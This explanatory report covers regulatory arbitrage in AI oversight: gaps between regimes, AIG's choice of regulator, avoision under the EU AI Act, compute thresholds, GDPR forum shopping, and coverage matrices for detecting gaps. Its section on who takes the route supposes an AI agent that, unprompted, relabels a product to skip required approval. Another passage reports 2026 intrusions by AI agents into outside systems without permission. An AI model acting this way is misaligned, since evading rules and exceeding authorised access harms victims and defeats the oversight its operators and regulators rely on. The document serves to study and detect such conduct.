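# How AI Systems and Their Operators Exploit Gaps Between Oversight Regimes, and How to Detect It

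## Gaps, overlaps and regulatory arbitrage

Many laws and authorities govern artificial intelligence (AI). A system that ranks job applicants may fall under data protection law, employment law and a law written for AI, such as the European Union's AI Act, and a different body may enforce each. The companies that build and run such systems can restructure their activities to fall under the lightest rules or to avoid oversight altogether. Lawyers and economists call this regulatory arbitrage. They have studied it mostly in banking and tax, and much of what they learned applies to AI. AI agents are systems that plan and carry out many steps towards a goal with little human input. They add a problem that finance never had, because they might find and exploit regulatory gaps by themselves.

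### Regimes, perimeters and gaps

An oversight regime is a set of rules together with the body that enforces them, such as a data protection law and its authority. Its perimeter is the boundary of what it covers. Two regimes overlap when both cover the same activity, and a company may then have to file two reports on one event. A gap is activity that the regimes together were meant to govern but that none effectively covers. If a legislature deliberately leaves hobby software unregulated, that software is outside the perimeter but not in a gap.

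Overlapping regimes often leave many gaps, because each applies only when a particular fact triggers it. For example, three laws might bear on chatbots that advise people in debt. One applies when a company stores personal data, another when it recommends a financial product, and the third when the customer pays. None of these laws covers a free chatbot that stores no personal data and recommends no financial product, even though it can still steer a debtor into a ruinous decision.

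Lawmakers also exempt activities on the assumption that another body oversees them. If that body's remit is narrower than the drafters supposed, or is later withdrawn, the exemption leaves activity without oversight. Other duties go unperformed because the authority with the statutory power to act lacks the staff or expertise, or does not believe the job belongs to it. Anyone who maps the rules from statute texts alone will wrongly mark such activity as covered.

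Having many regulators can make the neglect worse. The legal scholar Buzbee describes a "regulatory commons", in which many regulators share potential jurisdiction over a harm and none has primary authority. People who want something done do not know which regulator to approach, so they split their demands among several, and each sees only a fraction of the need. A regulator will probably escape blame for doing nothing, and if it does act, the others may undo its work. Buzbee expects long periods of inattention, broken by bursts of sometimes strict regulation after a crisis.

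Differences between regimes are not always faults. In *Exploiting Regulatory Inconsistencies*, Cauble (2017) considers a financial instrument that counts as debt for tax purposes and as equity for a bank's capital requirements, and concludes that inconsistency is not necessarily a problem in itself. A tax office and a bank supervisor need to know different things about the same instrument. Making all the rules alike is also difficult. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri (2025) expects governments to have to trade off the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmented rules.

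### What counts as regulatory arbitrage

Regulatory arbitrage means changing the form, location or legal label of an activity to get lighter rules while its substance stays much the same. This definition draws on two older ones. *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) repeats Partnoy's 1997 definition, which covers financial transactions designed specifically to cut costs or capture profits created by differing laws. Victor Fleischer's article on the subject, whose abstract appears in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010), starts from a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment. Partnoy's definition requires two differing rules, while Fleischer's can apply to a single rule that fits its object badly. Both matter for AI because a company can move a service to another country or relabel it without moving it.

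Ordinary financial arbitrage removes the price difference it exploits, because traders buy where an asset is cheap and sell where it is expensive until the two prices meet. Partnoy points out that regulatory arbitrage does not close the gap between rules. In his example, a bank holds a share priced at $100 and must set aside capital that costs it another 1%, so the position costs $101. A derivative with the same economic result carries a charge of only 0.5%, so it costs $100.50. The 50-cent saving remains however many banks switch to the derivative, because it comes from the rule and only a change in the rule can remove it. Whole industries can grow in such a gap. Economists whom Partnoy cites attribute more than half of the then-recent growth in shadow banking to heavier regulation of banks.

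Whether this conduct is lawful depends on the case. Suppose a law requires an outside audit of every company that automatically screens more than 10,000 job applicants a year. A company on course to screen 12,000 could turn clients away until it screens only 9,000. This is avoidance, which is lawful and consistent with the law's purpose, because the legislature chose to exempt small firms and the company has become one. If the company instead screens 12,000 applicants and reports 9,000, it breaks the law, which is evasion. It could also split into two subsidiaries that screen 6,000 applicants each, using the same model on the same servers for the same clients. Both subsidiaries would report truthfully, and neither would need an audit. Legal scholars call this avoision, meaning conduct that complies with the letter of a law while defeating its purpose.

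*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) turns the idea into a test for its taxonomy of avoision under the AI Act. The taxonomy includes a manoeuvre only if it complies with the letter of the Act, runs against the Act's intent and makes economic sense compared with complying. The first condition can be hard to apply. Fleischer called regulatory arbitrage a "perfectly legal planning technique", but Partnoy objects that this phrase discourages interesting questions. People who make these deals vary in how lawful they think the deals are, and he wants scholars to ask whether they reasonably believed that the transaction deserved the lighter treatment. That question also gives investigators a reason to collect evidence of what people believed at the time.

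### AIG and the Office of Thrift Supervision

Before its rescue in September 2008, American International Group (AIG) was the largest insurance organisation in the world. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller takes a fee and promises to pay if a bond or loan goes bad. An insurer has to hold reserves against promises like that. Eric Dinallo, New York's insurance superintendent during the crisis, testified that Financial Products had written about $440 billion of these swaps with essentially nothing behind them (Dinallo, 2010, *Testimony to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*).

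No regulator supervised the swaps themselves. In 2000, New York's insurance department decided that certain swaps were not insurance, and Congress exempted credit default swaps from securities and commodities regulation. State insurance departments looked at AIG's parent company only so far as it affected the insurers they regulated. The remaining supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), the federal agency for savings and loans, or thrifts, which had authority over the parent company because it owned a thrift.

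AIG founded the savings bank that determined who supervised the rest of the group, although the usual account, which Dinallo also gave, is that AIG bought it. The Office of Thrift Supervision's *Approval of Applications for Permission to Organize a Federal Savings Bank* (1999) permitted AIG to "organize and acquire" a new bank in Wilmington, Delaware. The bank stayed small. *Statement of Michael E. Finn* (2010), the testimony of an OTS regional director, put its assets at $1.1 billion, against about $1 trillion for the whole group at the end of 2007.

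Two official inquiries examined the effect. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded in the AIG chapter of its final report, titled *September 2008*, that AIG "engaged in regulatory arbitrage" by building a large business in an unregulated product, placing much of it in London and selecting a weak federal regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). It found that the OTS lacked the capability to supervise a company of that size and did not understand that its duty extended to the whole company. The OTS began an in-depth review of AIG's credit default swaps only ten days before AIG went to the Federal Reserve for a rescue. John Reich, a former OTS director, told the Commission that for his agency to claim responsibility for all of AIG was "like a gnat on an elephant".

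The European side of the business shows how one regulator's presence can lead another to do less. EU rules required a foreign financial group to have a home supervisor for the whole group, or the equivalent. The OTS sought that role, and the EU accepted it. The Congressional Oversight Panel, which the U.S. Congress created to oversee the bailout, found that European regulators then dealt with Financial Products only where its activities overlapped with those of a French subsidiary. But the OTS told the panel's staff that it had no authority over the swaps.

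Finn defended the agency. He testified that Financial Products had been in business for years before the OTS arrived, that the swaps were unregulated, and that Congress had designed the agency's powers to protect the thrift and its depositors, with which Financial Products had no dealings. He also cited criticisms of the unit's stress testing and accounting policies that the OTS had sent to AIG's board in March 2006. The congressional panel accepted little of this and held that the OTS had both the power and the duty to make the company curb its risks. But it doubted that the OTS, or even a more coherent set of regulators, would have prevented the build-up of risks that AIG's own managers did not understand. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission was more confident that treating the swaps as insurance would have stopped AIG from taking such risks, because the company would have had to hold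 reserves. Together, the findings attribute more of the damage to the exemption for swaps than to the choice of regulator. Congress made that exemption deliberately, and it became a gap only because group supervision, which was supposed to cover the whole company, did not cover the swaps either.

AIG's motive is less clear than the Commission's wording suggests. American Banker, in *AIG Becomes One Of The Last Insurers To Get Thrift Charter*, reported at the time that AIG had waited more than two years for approval, and that under the incoming financial reform law it might have had to give up its commercial businesses, including a ski resort in Vermont, to own a thrift. By Finn's account, Financial Products wrote most of the swaps between 2003 and 2005, so AIG can hardly have sought a charter in the 1990s to shelter them. But AIG did choose its supervisor, as other firms did. Digital Insurance,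 in *AIG Bailout*, explains that most non-banking firms that wanted a deposit-taking business took the thrift charter to avoid Federal Reserve oversight. The agencies had a financial reason to welcome these firms because, as LAist reported, banks pay the regulator they choose.

AIG's customers were exploiting rules too. European banks bought about $307 billion of the swaps, according to a press account that Dinallo quoted, because the protection let them hold less capital against their assets. The rescue then opened a new gap, because once the government had taken its stake, AIG no longer met the legal definition of a savings and loan holding company and the OTS stopped supervising it. *AIG Remains in TARP* (2012), a report by the bailout's special inspector general (SIGTARP), noted that AIG's non-insurance financial business had since gone more than two years without a consolidated banking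 regulator.

### Who takes the route

People made the decisions at AIG, but with AI systems, decisions can also originate elsewhere. An investigator needs to know where a decision originated because the evidence differs by source.

In the familiar case, an operator (the person or company that builds, deploys or directs an AI system) deliberately plans how to avoid a rule. Suppose a lender must get approval, which takes six weeks, before it offers automated loan advice. Its managers ask a law firm how to avoid the wait, and the firm suggests relabelling the product as "financial education". The plan will leave a record in emails, an invoice and probably a memo that names the rule.

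Now suppose the managers don't ask a lawyer, but tell an AI agent to cut the product's launch costs by a fifth. The agent reads the rules, finds the education label and fills in the forms. The managers wanted the saving and may never have heard of the rule. An investigator who searches their emails for mentions of the rule will find nothing, and has to look at the agent's instructions and logs.

An agent may also find the route unprompted. Here the managers ask only for a launch by Friday and mention neither costs nor regulation. The agent treats the six-week wait as an obstacle like any other and files the product under the label that needs no approval. Nobody at the company intended anything beyond launching the product. The company may still be legally responsible, but there would be little evidence to satisfy a test based on its purpose.

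### When a gap is worth using

Partnoy supplies the economics in a sentence: rational market participants engage in regulatory arbitrage until its expected costs outweigh its expected benefits. As a decision rule, an operator gains from a gap when

*S* > *C* + *p* × *F*

where *S* is the compliance cost saved, *C* the cost of finding the gap and restructuring to fit it, *p* the chance of a penalty and *F* its size. Conduct within the letter of the law still carries some *p*, because a court or regulator may apply a substance test, which looks at what an arrangement does in fact and disregards its form.

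In a hypothetical case, complying would cost an operator €400,000, the upper estimate that Yew and colleagues cite for bringing some AI systems into line with the AI Act. Using a gap to avoid compliance would cost €120,000 for lawyers and restructuring, plus an expected €100,000 from a 2% chance of a €5 million penalty. The operator would save €180,000. If an AI model can do the legal reasoning and drafting, the €120,000 might fall to €10,000, which would raise the saving to €290,000.

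For a gap of that size, cheap reasoning changes the profit but not the decision. It can change the decision when the gap is small. Suppose exploiting a gap saves only €30,000 and carries a 2% chance of a €250,000 penalty.

| Gap and method | Saved | Search and restructuring | Expected penalty | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gap, lawyers | €400,000 | €120,000 | €100,000 | +€180,000 |
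| Large gap, cheap reasoning | €400,000 | €10,000 | €100,000 | +€290,000 |
| Small gap, lawyers | €30,000 | €120,000 | €5,000 | −€95,000 |
| Small gap, cheap reasoning | €30,000 | €10,000 | €5,000 | +€15,000 |

No sensible company pays a lawyer €120,000 to exploit a gap that saves it €30,000, and until now that has protected many badly drafted rules. If cheap reasoning cuts the cost to €10,000, exploiting the same gap becomes profitable for this company and every other in its position. Cheap reasoning also makes deterrence harder. To make exploiting the large gap unprofitable, the chance of a penalty has to exceed 7.8%, up from 5.6% with lawyers.

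The fall to €10,000 is an assumption, and it is more plausible for some routes than others. A new label costs little beyond the legal work. A new subsidiary also needs directors and accounts, and the cost of moving servers abroad does not depend on who devised the plan.

The rule also leaves out many of the constraints that hold people back. Elizabeth Pollman, in *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), asks why companies do not engage in more arbitrage when it is so profitable, and cites Fleischer's list of constraints: transaction costs, and legal, professional, ethical and political constraints. Several of these depend on people. A lawyer may refuse to sign an opinion to protect their reputation, and a company that gives the job to an agent saves the lawyer's fee but also removes that check. The agent also does not pay the fine, and if its instructions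 mention only costs, it may compare *S* with *C*, ignore the penalty, and take routes on which its operator should expect to lose money.

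## Mapping what each regime covers and what none covers

An investigator can look for gaps with a coverage matrix, a table that lists a system's activities down the side and the oversight regimes across the top. Filling in the cells takes difficult legal work, and even careful work will leave some of them wrong.

### Building the matrix

The investigator first lists the system's activities as the rows of a table, because starting from a statute would show only what that statute mentions. For most AI systems, these activities include data collection, training, testing, use inside the company, release, updates and incidents. Each service the system provides to users needs its own row, since different laws may govern, for example, its advice and its payments. The columns list every regime that might apply, including laws older than AI, and the authority that enforces each.

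Every cell then gets one of five marks:

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Covered | A duty applies today and an authority checks it |
| Exempt | The law reaches the activity but excuses it |
| Below threshold | The duty starts at a number that the system or company has not reached |
| Silent | No rule addresses the activity, or none has taken effect yet |
| Covered but unenforced | A duty applies on paper, but nobody checks it |

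The investigator notes next to each mark the provision that supports it and the date of the last check. A row with no "covered" mark is only a possible gap. The preamble of an EU law or the debates on a bill will often show whether lawmakers left the activity out on purpose.

In a second pass, the team checks whether the operator could move from each covered cell to an uncovered one by changing just one thing about the activity, either its form, its place or its label. Adding a human reviewer changes the form, serving customers from another country changes the place, and calling loan advice "education" changes the label. With eight activities and five regimes, that makes 120 questions, which a small team can work through. Checking only single changes is a compromise, since a determined operator can combine two, but single changes tend to be the easiest, so operators are most likely to make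 them.

### The AI Act in December 2026

The AI Act puts most of its duties on providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market under their own name, and fewer on deployers, who use the system. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component in certain regulated products, or if its provider intends it for a use listed in an annex, such as hiring, education or credit assessment. General-purpose models, which can do many tasks and go into many products, have separate rules.

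Most of the high-risk duties should have started on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, came into force and postponed them. Lawmakers gave their reasons in the preamble: technical standards were late, and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that assess and supervise such systems. The delay leaves many other duties in place, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* points out. The timetable now looks like this:

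| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent; marking of synthetic content by generators that were on the market before August |
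| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in the annex |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for safety components in products |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the high-risk duties start, unless their design changes significantly after that date. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could keep it in use for years without meeting those duties, while a rival that launches in January 2028 would have to meet them all. The second pass should therefore also check whether an earlier launch would exempt a system.

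### Scope, exemptions and categories

Yew and colleagues sort avoision under the Act into three tiers, which work well as a checklist for finding it. An operator can try to stay outside the Act's scope, claim one of its exemptions, or land in a category with lighter requirements.

The AI Act's scope depends on its definition of an AI system, which must be machine-based and operate with some autonomy. An operator might place a human reviewer between the software and the customer and argue that the software only advises. People over-rely on automated advice, so the reviewer may remove little of the risk, and if the reviewer approves nearly everything, the software is effectively making the decisions. Similarly, in the United States, legal scholars have argued that placing a medical professional at the output end can sometimes keep software out of medical device regulation. Under the AI Act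 the argument looks weak, because the definition lists "recommendations" among an AI system's outputs. A bolder version puts the reviewer outside the EU, so that a human decision crosses the border instead of an AI output. The preamble says that the Act should cover foreign systems whose output is intended for use in the Union, but it does not settle whether the Act still applies when a human makes a decision in between.

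The most tempting exemption is the one for systems that exist "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A company could label product development as research and later use the results in its products. Yew and colleagues compare this with Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption in the whaling rules. They note that the Act does not clearly exclude commercial research. Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that using AI to speed up commercial model development should not qualify. The word "sole" supports their narrower reading. The open-source exemption is more limited than it seems, because it does not cover high-risk systems, banned practices or systems with transparency duties.

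A system's risk category depends largely on its intended purpose, which the provider describes. A provider could try to keep a tutoring system out of the high-risk category by describing it as a general assistant and not mentioning schools. This is especially easy with AI agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems, but an agent that can do many kinds of work has no obvious purpose, so it may stay out of the high-risk category even when people use it for high-risk work.

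Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 would narrow this route. A general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not help if the provider's other material showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

The amended Act still contains a related gap. When a customer turns a system into a high-risk one, the customer takes over the provider's duties, and the original provider must supply documentation and technical access. The original provider is exempt from this requirement if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one. A clause in the terms of service can therefore leave a small customer with all the duties but without the documents it needs to meet them.

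Most of these strategies are hypotheses. Because the law is so new, Yew and colleagues found little documentation of avoision under it and relied heavily on precedents from other fields. They warn that courts may make some of the strategies implausible, and they wrote before the 2026 amendment. An investigator can use their list to decide where to look, but it is not evidence that any company has used these strategies.

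### Systems that never leave the company

AI laws usually impose duties when a product is released, so use inside the developing company is a promising row to check for gaps. The stakes can be high because staff often get models with fewer safeguards than customers do, and companies may let those models change code or start training runs. Kwon and Casper examined how four frameworks treat such use: the AI Act with its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and a federal bill. They found three gaps.

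The first is unclear scope. The federal bill defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying non-compliant systems does not cover those that stay in-house. California and New York require large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, and to send the state a confidential summary of their assessments every quarter. Developers must also review those assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". The EU AI Act applies when a company puts a system into service for its own use, but for a model on its own, it refers only to placing the model on the market. Kwon and Casper think the Act covers most internally used models anyway, because a company has to build a model into a system before its staff can do much with it.

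Compliance checks also happen at fixed points, while internal systems change continuously. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then retrains it daily on its own code and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be far more capable. The company decides which changes are large enough to require a new disclosure, and it can judge each small step immaterial. California and New York would receive their next quarterly summary, but not the test results behind it. The EU's code of practice ties reassessment to changes in capability instead of the calendar, but the provider still decides whether a change is material.

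The remaining gap is a lack of information about internal systems. Customers, journalists and outside researchers notice problems in released products, but they don't see the systems a company uses only internally. The federal bill would let officials demand code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but only from companies they already know are covered, and only the company has the facts needed to establish that. New York eases the problem by making large developers register and renew every two years, although the register does not list their internal systems. California has no register, but it protects whistleblowers, which New York's Act does not.

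Kwon and Casper worked from the legal texts as they stood in January 2026. They show where a company could keep a system hidden, but not that any company has done so.

### Duties that begin at a number

Many cells depend on a compute threshold, which is a set number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Some also depend on the developer's revenue.

| Law | Training compute | Yearly revenue | Duties that begin |
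|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ operations | No threshold | Notifying the Commission, assessing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | No threshold | Transparency reports, reports of critical safety incidents |
| California SB 53, large developers | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million | Published safety framework, quarterly summaries on internal use |
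| New York RAISE Act, large developers | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million | Similar duties, plus registration |

The EU threshold is a tenth of the American one, so a model that took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train triggers the extra duties in the EU but not in California or New York. Some duties also depend on revenue. A start-up that earns $100 million and trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations has to report critical incidents in California, but does not have to send the state summaries about internal use.

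A company can split into smaller ones to stay below a threshold, as in the hiring audit example, and some lawmakers have prepared for this. California counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates together with its own. The European Union lets small companies run a simplified quality management system only if they have no partner or linked enterprises. Compute thresholds are harder to protect. Yew and colleagues point out that a developer can use a model above the threshold to train a smaller one that stays below it and performs nearly as well. A developer can also spread training over so many devices that nobody can measure the total compute. Aggregate data could show whether developers do bunch just below a threshold.

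The American approach, which bases coverage on the developer's size, avoids arguments about what a system is for, but Gardhouse and colleagues warn that it may miss highly capable agents from smaller companies.

### Testing the map on the 2026 intrusions

In 2026, AI agents from three companies got into outside organisations' computer systems without permission. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, summarises MIT Technology Review's investigation of the legal consequences. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had entered Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. Outside researchers later found undisclosed intrusions by OpenAI agents in May, into a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems. Anthropic disclosed four incidents involving its model Claude, and Google confirmed that its model Gemini had hacked other companies.

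California and New York both require developers to report critical safety incidents, but they define these incidents narrowly, so a map based on the statutes' headings would overstate what they cover. California gives a developer 15 days to report and New York 72 hours, and both require a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to *Media Monitor*, the laws of California, New York and Illinois count only events that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or that involve deception which materially increases catastrophic risk. California's statute also covers loss of control and stolen or altered model weights, but only when they result in death or bodily injury.

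The digest mentions no injuries and no damage on that scale. The deception clause fits better, but in California it covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, and an agent can break into somebody else's system without doing that. MIT Technology Review concluded that OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose the incidents, so the right mark in these states is "below threshold".

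The definitions depend mostly on the harm done, so an intrusion that would have been disastrous against a different target goes unreported if the actual target suffered little harm. A high threshold spares regulators many trivial reports, but MIT Technology Review attributes the present law largely to industry lobbying. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required broader incident reporting.

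EU coverage looks better on paper. Signatories to the code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, commit to reporting serious incidents throughout a model's life, even if they never release the model. The code's examples include "serious cybersecurity breaches". A company has to report only if it can establish a causal link between its model and the incident, and Gardhouse and colleagues expect trouble with this condition. With agents, harm may come from the model, its tools and the settings together. Establishing the link would probably be easier here, because the companies' own agents carried out the intrusions. *Media Monitor* does not mention any report to the EU's AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, but a company could have filed one without announcing it.

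Data protection law offers little help here because it requires the organisation that held the data to report a breach, and in this case that organisation was the victim. California, Alabama, Montana and a coalition of 15 other US states have instead turned to consumer protection laws, written for companies that cheat their customers, to demand information from OpenAI. The matrix should include a column for general laws of this kind. They let an authority demand information once it has heard of an incident, but they do not require anyone to report one.

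### One matrix in full

A hypothetical company has its offices and servers outside the EU, the UK and the United States. Its agent, which runs on a large American developer's model, recommends loans and pays users' bills by sending instructions to their banks, without ever holding the users' money. The company earns $20 million a year and has 30,000 users in each of the EU, the UK and California.

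| Activity | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the underlying model | Covered; duties fall on the model's developer | Silent | Covered if the model passed 10²⁶ operations; duties fall on its developer |
| Internal trials by staff abroad | Silent | Silent | Below threshold |
| Telling users that they are dealing with an AI | Covered, perhaps unenforced | Silent | Covered, within limits |
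| Recommending loans | AI Act silent until December 2027, then unclear | Covered, if the business takes place in the UK | AI law silent; general consumer law applies |
| Making payments | AI Act silent; payments law covers it | Payments law covers it | Probably silent, since the company holds no money |
| Handling personal data | Covered | Covered | Below threshold |
| Reporting that the agent led users into ruinous loans | Silent until December 2027, then unclear | Unclear | Below threshold |

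*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes a UK policy of regulating AI where people use it, through existing regulators, with no law on the development of the most advanced models. The table therefore marks training in the UK as "silent", while loans and payments fall to the financial regulator, which licenses credit brokers and payment firms. California's bot disclosure rule covers bots that mislead people online about being artificial in order to sell something or influence a vote. The state's privacy law applies to businesses with more than about $26.6 million in yearly revenue or the data of at least 100,000 residents, and this company has neither.

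The company would gain very little by moving its servers. The amended Act applies to providers that place AI systems on the EU market "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located" there, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). EU and UK data protection laws also apply to companies abroad that offer services to people in the EU or the UK. The company's best argument based on location is in the UK loans cell, where it could claim that it does its credit business abroad.

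How a company describes its agent can affect whether the AI Act's high-risk duties apply. According to the National Law Review, credit assessment is on the Act's high-risk list, with duties that start on 2 December 2027. If the company says that its agent estimates whether users can repay, the agent is probably high-risk. If it says that the agent "helps users compare loans", it can argue that the list does not apply, even though the calculation may be the same. Launching before the deadline and then leaving the design unchanged would also avoid the duties.

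EU and UK law requires firms that start payments from a customer's bank account to be licensed. The company could make users tap a button before each payment and argue that the users start the payments themselves. This is the same tactic as using a nominal reviewer, except that the customer is the reviewer. Whether the argument succeeds would depend on how much the user really decides.

As at AIG, the company's structure also determines who supervises it. Under the amended Act, the AI Office alone supervises a system if the same corporate group built both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. This company buys its model, so a national authority supervises it. If the company became a regulated financial institution, a financial supervisor would normally take over. Its duties under the Act would be the same in each case.

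The last row is the best candidate for a real gap. Suppose the agent steers thousands of people into loans they cannot repay, without a data leak or an unauthorised payment. In the EU, the duty to report serious incidents is outside the postponed chapter, but it applies to providers of high-risk systems, and the rule that defines which systems are high-risk has been postponed. In California, the company is not a frontier developer, and the harm would not meet the definition anyway. A UK supervisor might hear of the case if the company holds a licence. Otherwise, the authorities would probably depend on complaints from users, who may not know that others received the same advice.

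### Where the map misleads

The marks on the map go out of date as the law changes. A map from early July 2026 would have shown the high-risk duties starting within weeks, but by the end of the month they had been delayed by 16 months for the uses listed in the annex. The UK column relies on an account from 2025, when the government had promised to regulate the most advanced models but had not yet done so. Changes to EU data protection law were still under negotiation when White & Case described the AI Omnibus. An investigator should recheck any cell a finding depends on, starting with those that a pending bill could change.

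Other marks are unreliable because the terms are unclear. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compares eleven official and academic frameworks and reports that no widely adopted, binding legal definition of "agentic AI" exists. The European Data Protection Supervisor reserves the term for systems that coordinate several sub-agents, while the UK's data protection regulator uses it for a language model combined with tools. If the credit agent runs as a single model with tools, it would fit only the UK description. Both descriptions are guidance and create no duties by themselves, but a company could truthfully give opposite answers to UK and EU regulators' questionnaires about "agentic AI".

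Even specialists find classification difficult. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an expert study of 106 uses of AI, nearly 40% of which did not fall clearly into any of the Act's risk classes. The study dates from March 2023, when the Act was still a draft, so the share may differ under the final text. The difficulty is still a reason to have two people fill in the matrix separately and to treat each disagreement as a possible route for exploiting a gap.

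The most serious mistake is to mark something "covered" just because a statute says it is. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty on deployers to put those oversight measures into practice. A map with only one row for "human oversight" would hide this gap.

Staffing also affects what a regime can cover in practice. The AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units that also handle matters such as research funding. METR, a private organisation that tests advanced models, employed 30 people for a much narrower task. The AI Omnibus has since given the Office more systems to supervise. Member states were still deciding how to organise and staff their own authorities when Gardhouse and colleagues wrote in 2026.

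A "covered" mark is more reliable if it is based on something an authority has done, such as opening a case or demanding documents. Under the amended Act, the AI Office must publish its decisions when it finds that a company has broken the rules on systems the Office supervises, or when it makes a company's promises binding. For duties that have only just begun, a lack of recorded action is weak evidence that they aren't being enforced. If several years pass without a decision or any other sign of activity, the investigator should change the mark to "covered but unenforced".

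## Data protection: choosing the regulator and staying out of its reach

Even where a duty clearly applies, a company may be able to influence who enforces it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 2018 across the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The rules are the same in all 30 countries, but each country has its own authority, and some authorities have more staff or are more willing to confront companies. A company can therefore go forum shopping, which means arranging its affairs so that its preferred regulator handles its case. It can also stay out of Europe altogether, in which case any authority may rule against it but will have difficulty collecting a fine.

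### How the one-stop shop works

The operator of a chatbot used across Europe could in principle face 30 investigations of the same conduct. The GDPR's one-stop shop instead puts one authority in charge. It applies to cross-border processing, meaning the use of personal data by a company's offices in several member states, or by one office in a way that substantially affects people in several member states. Suppose a company runs its European business from Dublin, and a user in Vienna complains that its chatbot has invented facts about him.

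1. The authorities work out where the company has its main establishment. By the legal definition, which the law firm Hunton's *EDPB adopts opinion on the notion of main establishment* sets out, this is its central administration in the EU, unless another of its EU offices decides why and how the company uses personal data. If the company has a single EU office, that office counts.
2. The authority of that country becomes the lead authority. Here it is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), and the Austrian authority passes the complaint on to it.
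3. The Austrian authority stays involved as a concerned authority, and so does any other whose residents the processing substantially affects.
4. The DPC investigates and sends the concerned authorities a draft decision. They have four weeks to object, with reasons.
5. If the DPC rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national authorities sit. The Board's ruling binds the DPC, which must issue its final decision accordingly.

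There are a few exceptions. A national authority can keep a case that affects people only in its own country, take provisional measures when the matter is urgent, or act if the lead authority declines the case.

At the first step, the company indirectly chooses its regulator by deciding where to put its European headquarters, which staff take the decisions there and when the office opens. It then deals with one authority instead of up to 30. If that authority is slow, the company gains even when the fine is as high as it would have been elsewhere. A €100 million fine due in seven years costs only about €58 million in today's money if the company can earn 8% a year in the meantime.

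### Does settling in Ireland pay?

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the DPC leads many of the largest cases. *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* (2026), from the trade news site PPC Land, attributes their presence to Irish corporate tax. Several arrived years before the GDPR, so they can hardly have come for its one-stop shop, though they may benefit from it.

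The DPC's fines could add up to a large total even if it were a lenient regulator, because it supervises some of the richest companies in the world and the GDPR ties the maximum fine to a company's revenue. By July 2024 it had imposed about €2.8 billion in fines, more than any other authority. In 2025 it imposed €531 million of the €1.15 billion in fines across the EEA, and nearly all of that €531 million came from one decision against TikTok.

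The privacy campaign group noyb objects that Ireland has collected only 0.6% of the DPC's fines against major companies. The figure is low mostly because litigation is slow, with billions still under appeal. The delay benefits the companies greatly, but it is not evidence that the DPC is lenient with them. Fines are also rare elsewhere. Only 1.3% of GDPR cases across the EEA ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023. Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and imposed two fines that year, totalling €47,000.

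On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, a complainant challenged Meta's handling of sensitive data. In January 2025, more than six and a half years later, the EU's General Court held that the DPC had to investigate what it had left out. The court rejected the DPC's argument that reopening its files would cause delays. In a separate dispute over WhatsApp, which Meta owns, authorities from Germany, France, Italy and other countries objected to the DPC's draft decision, and the Board required a significantly higher fine. The DPC's final decision, in August 2021, set the fine at €225 million.

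An overloaded regulator and a reluctant one can both take years over a complaint, so the delay in the Meta case could have either cause. The WhatsApp case is better evidence of leniency, because a staff shortage does not explain why a finished draft proposed a low fine. But it is one case, and the authorities may have disagreed in good faith about how to calculate fines. To separate leniency from caseload, a researcher would have to compare similar complaints under different lead authorities and adjust for the number of cases per investigator. PPC Land puts the DPC's staff at 175.

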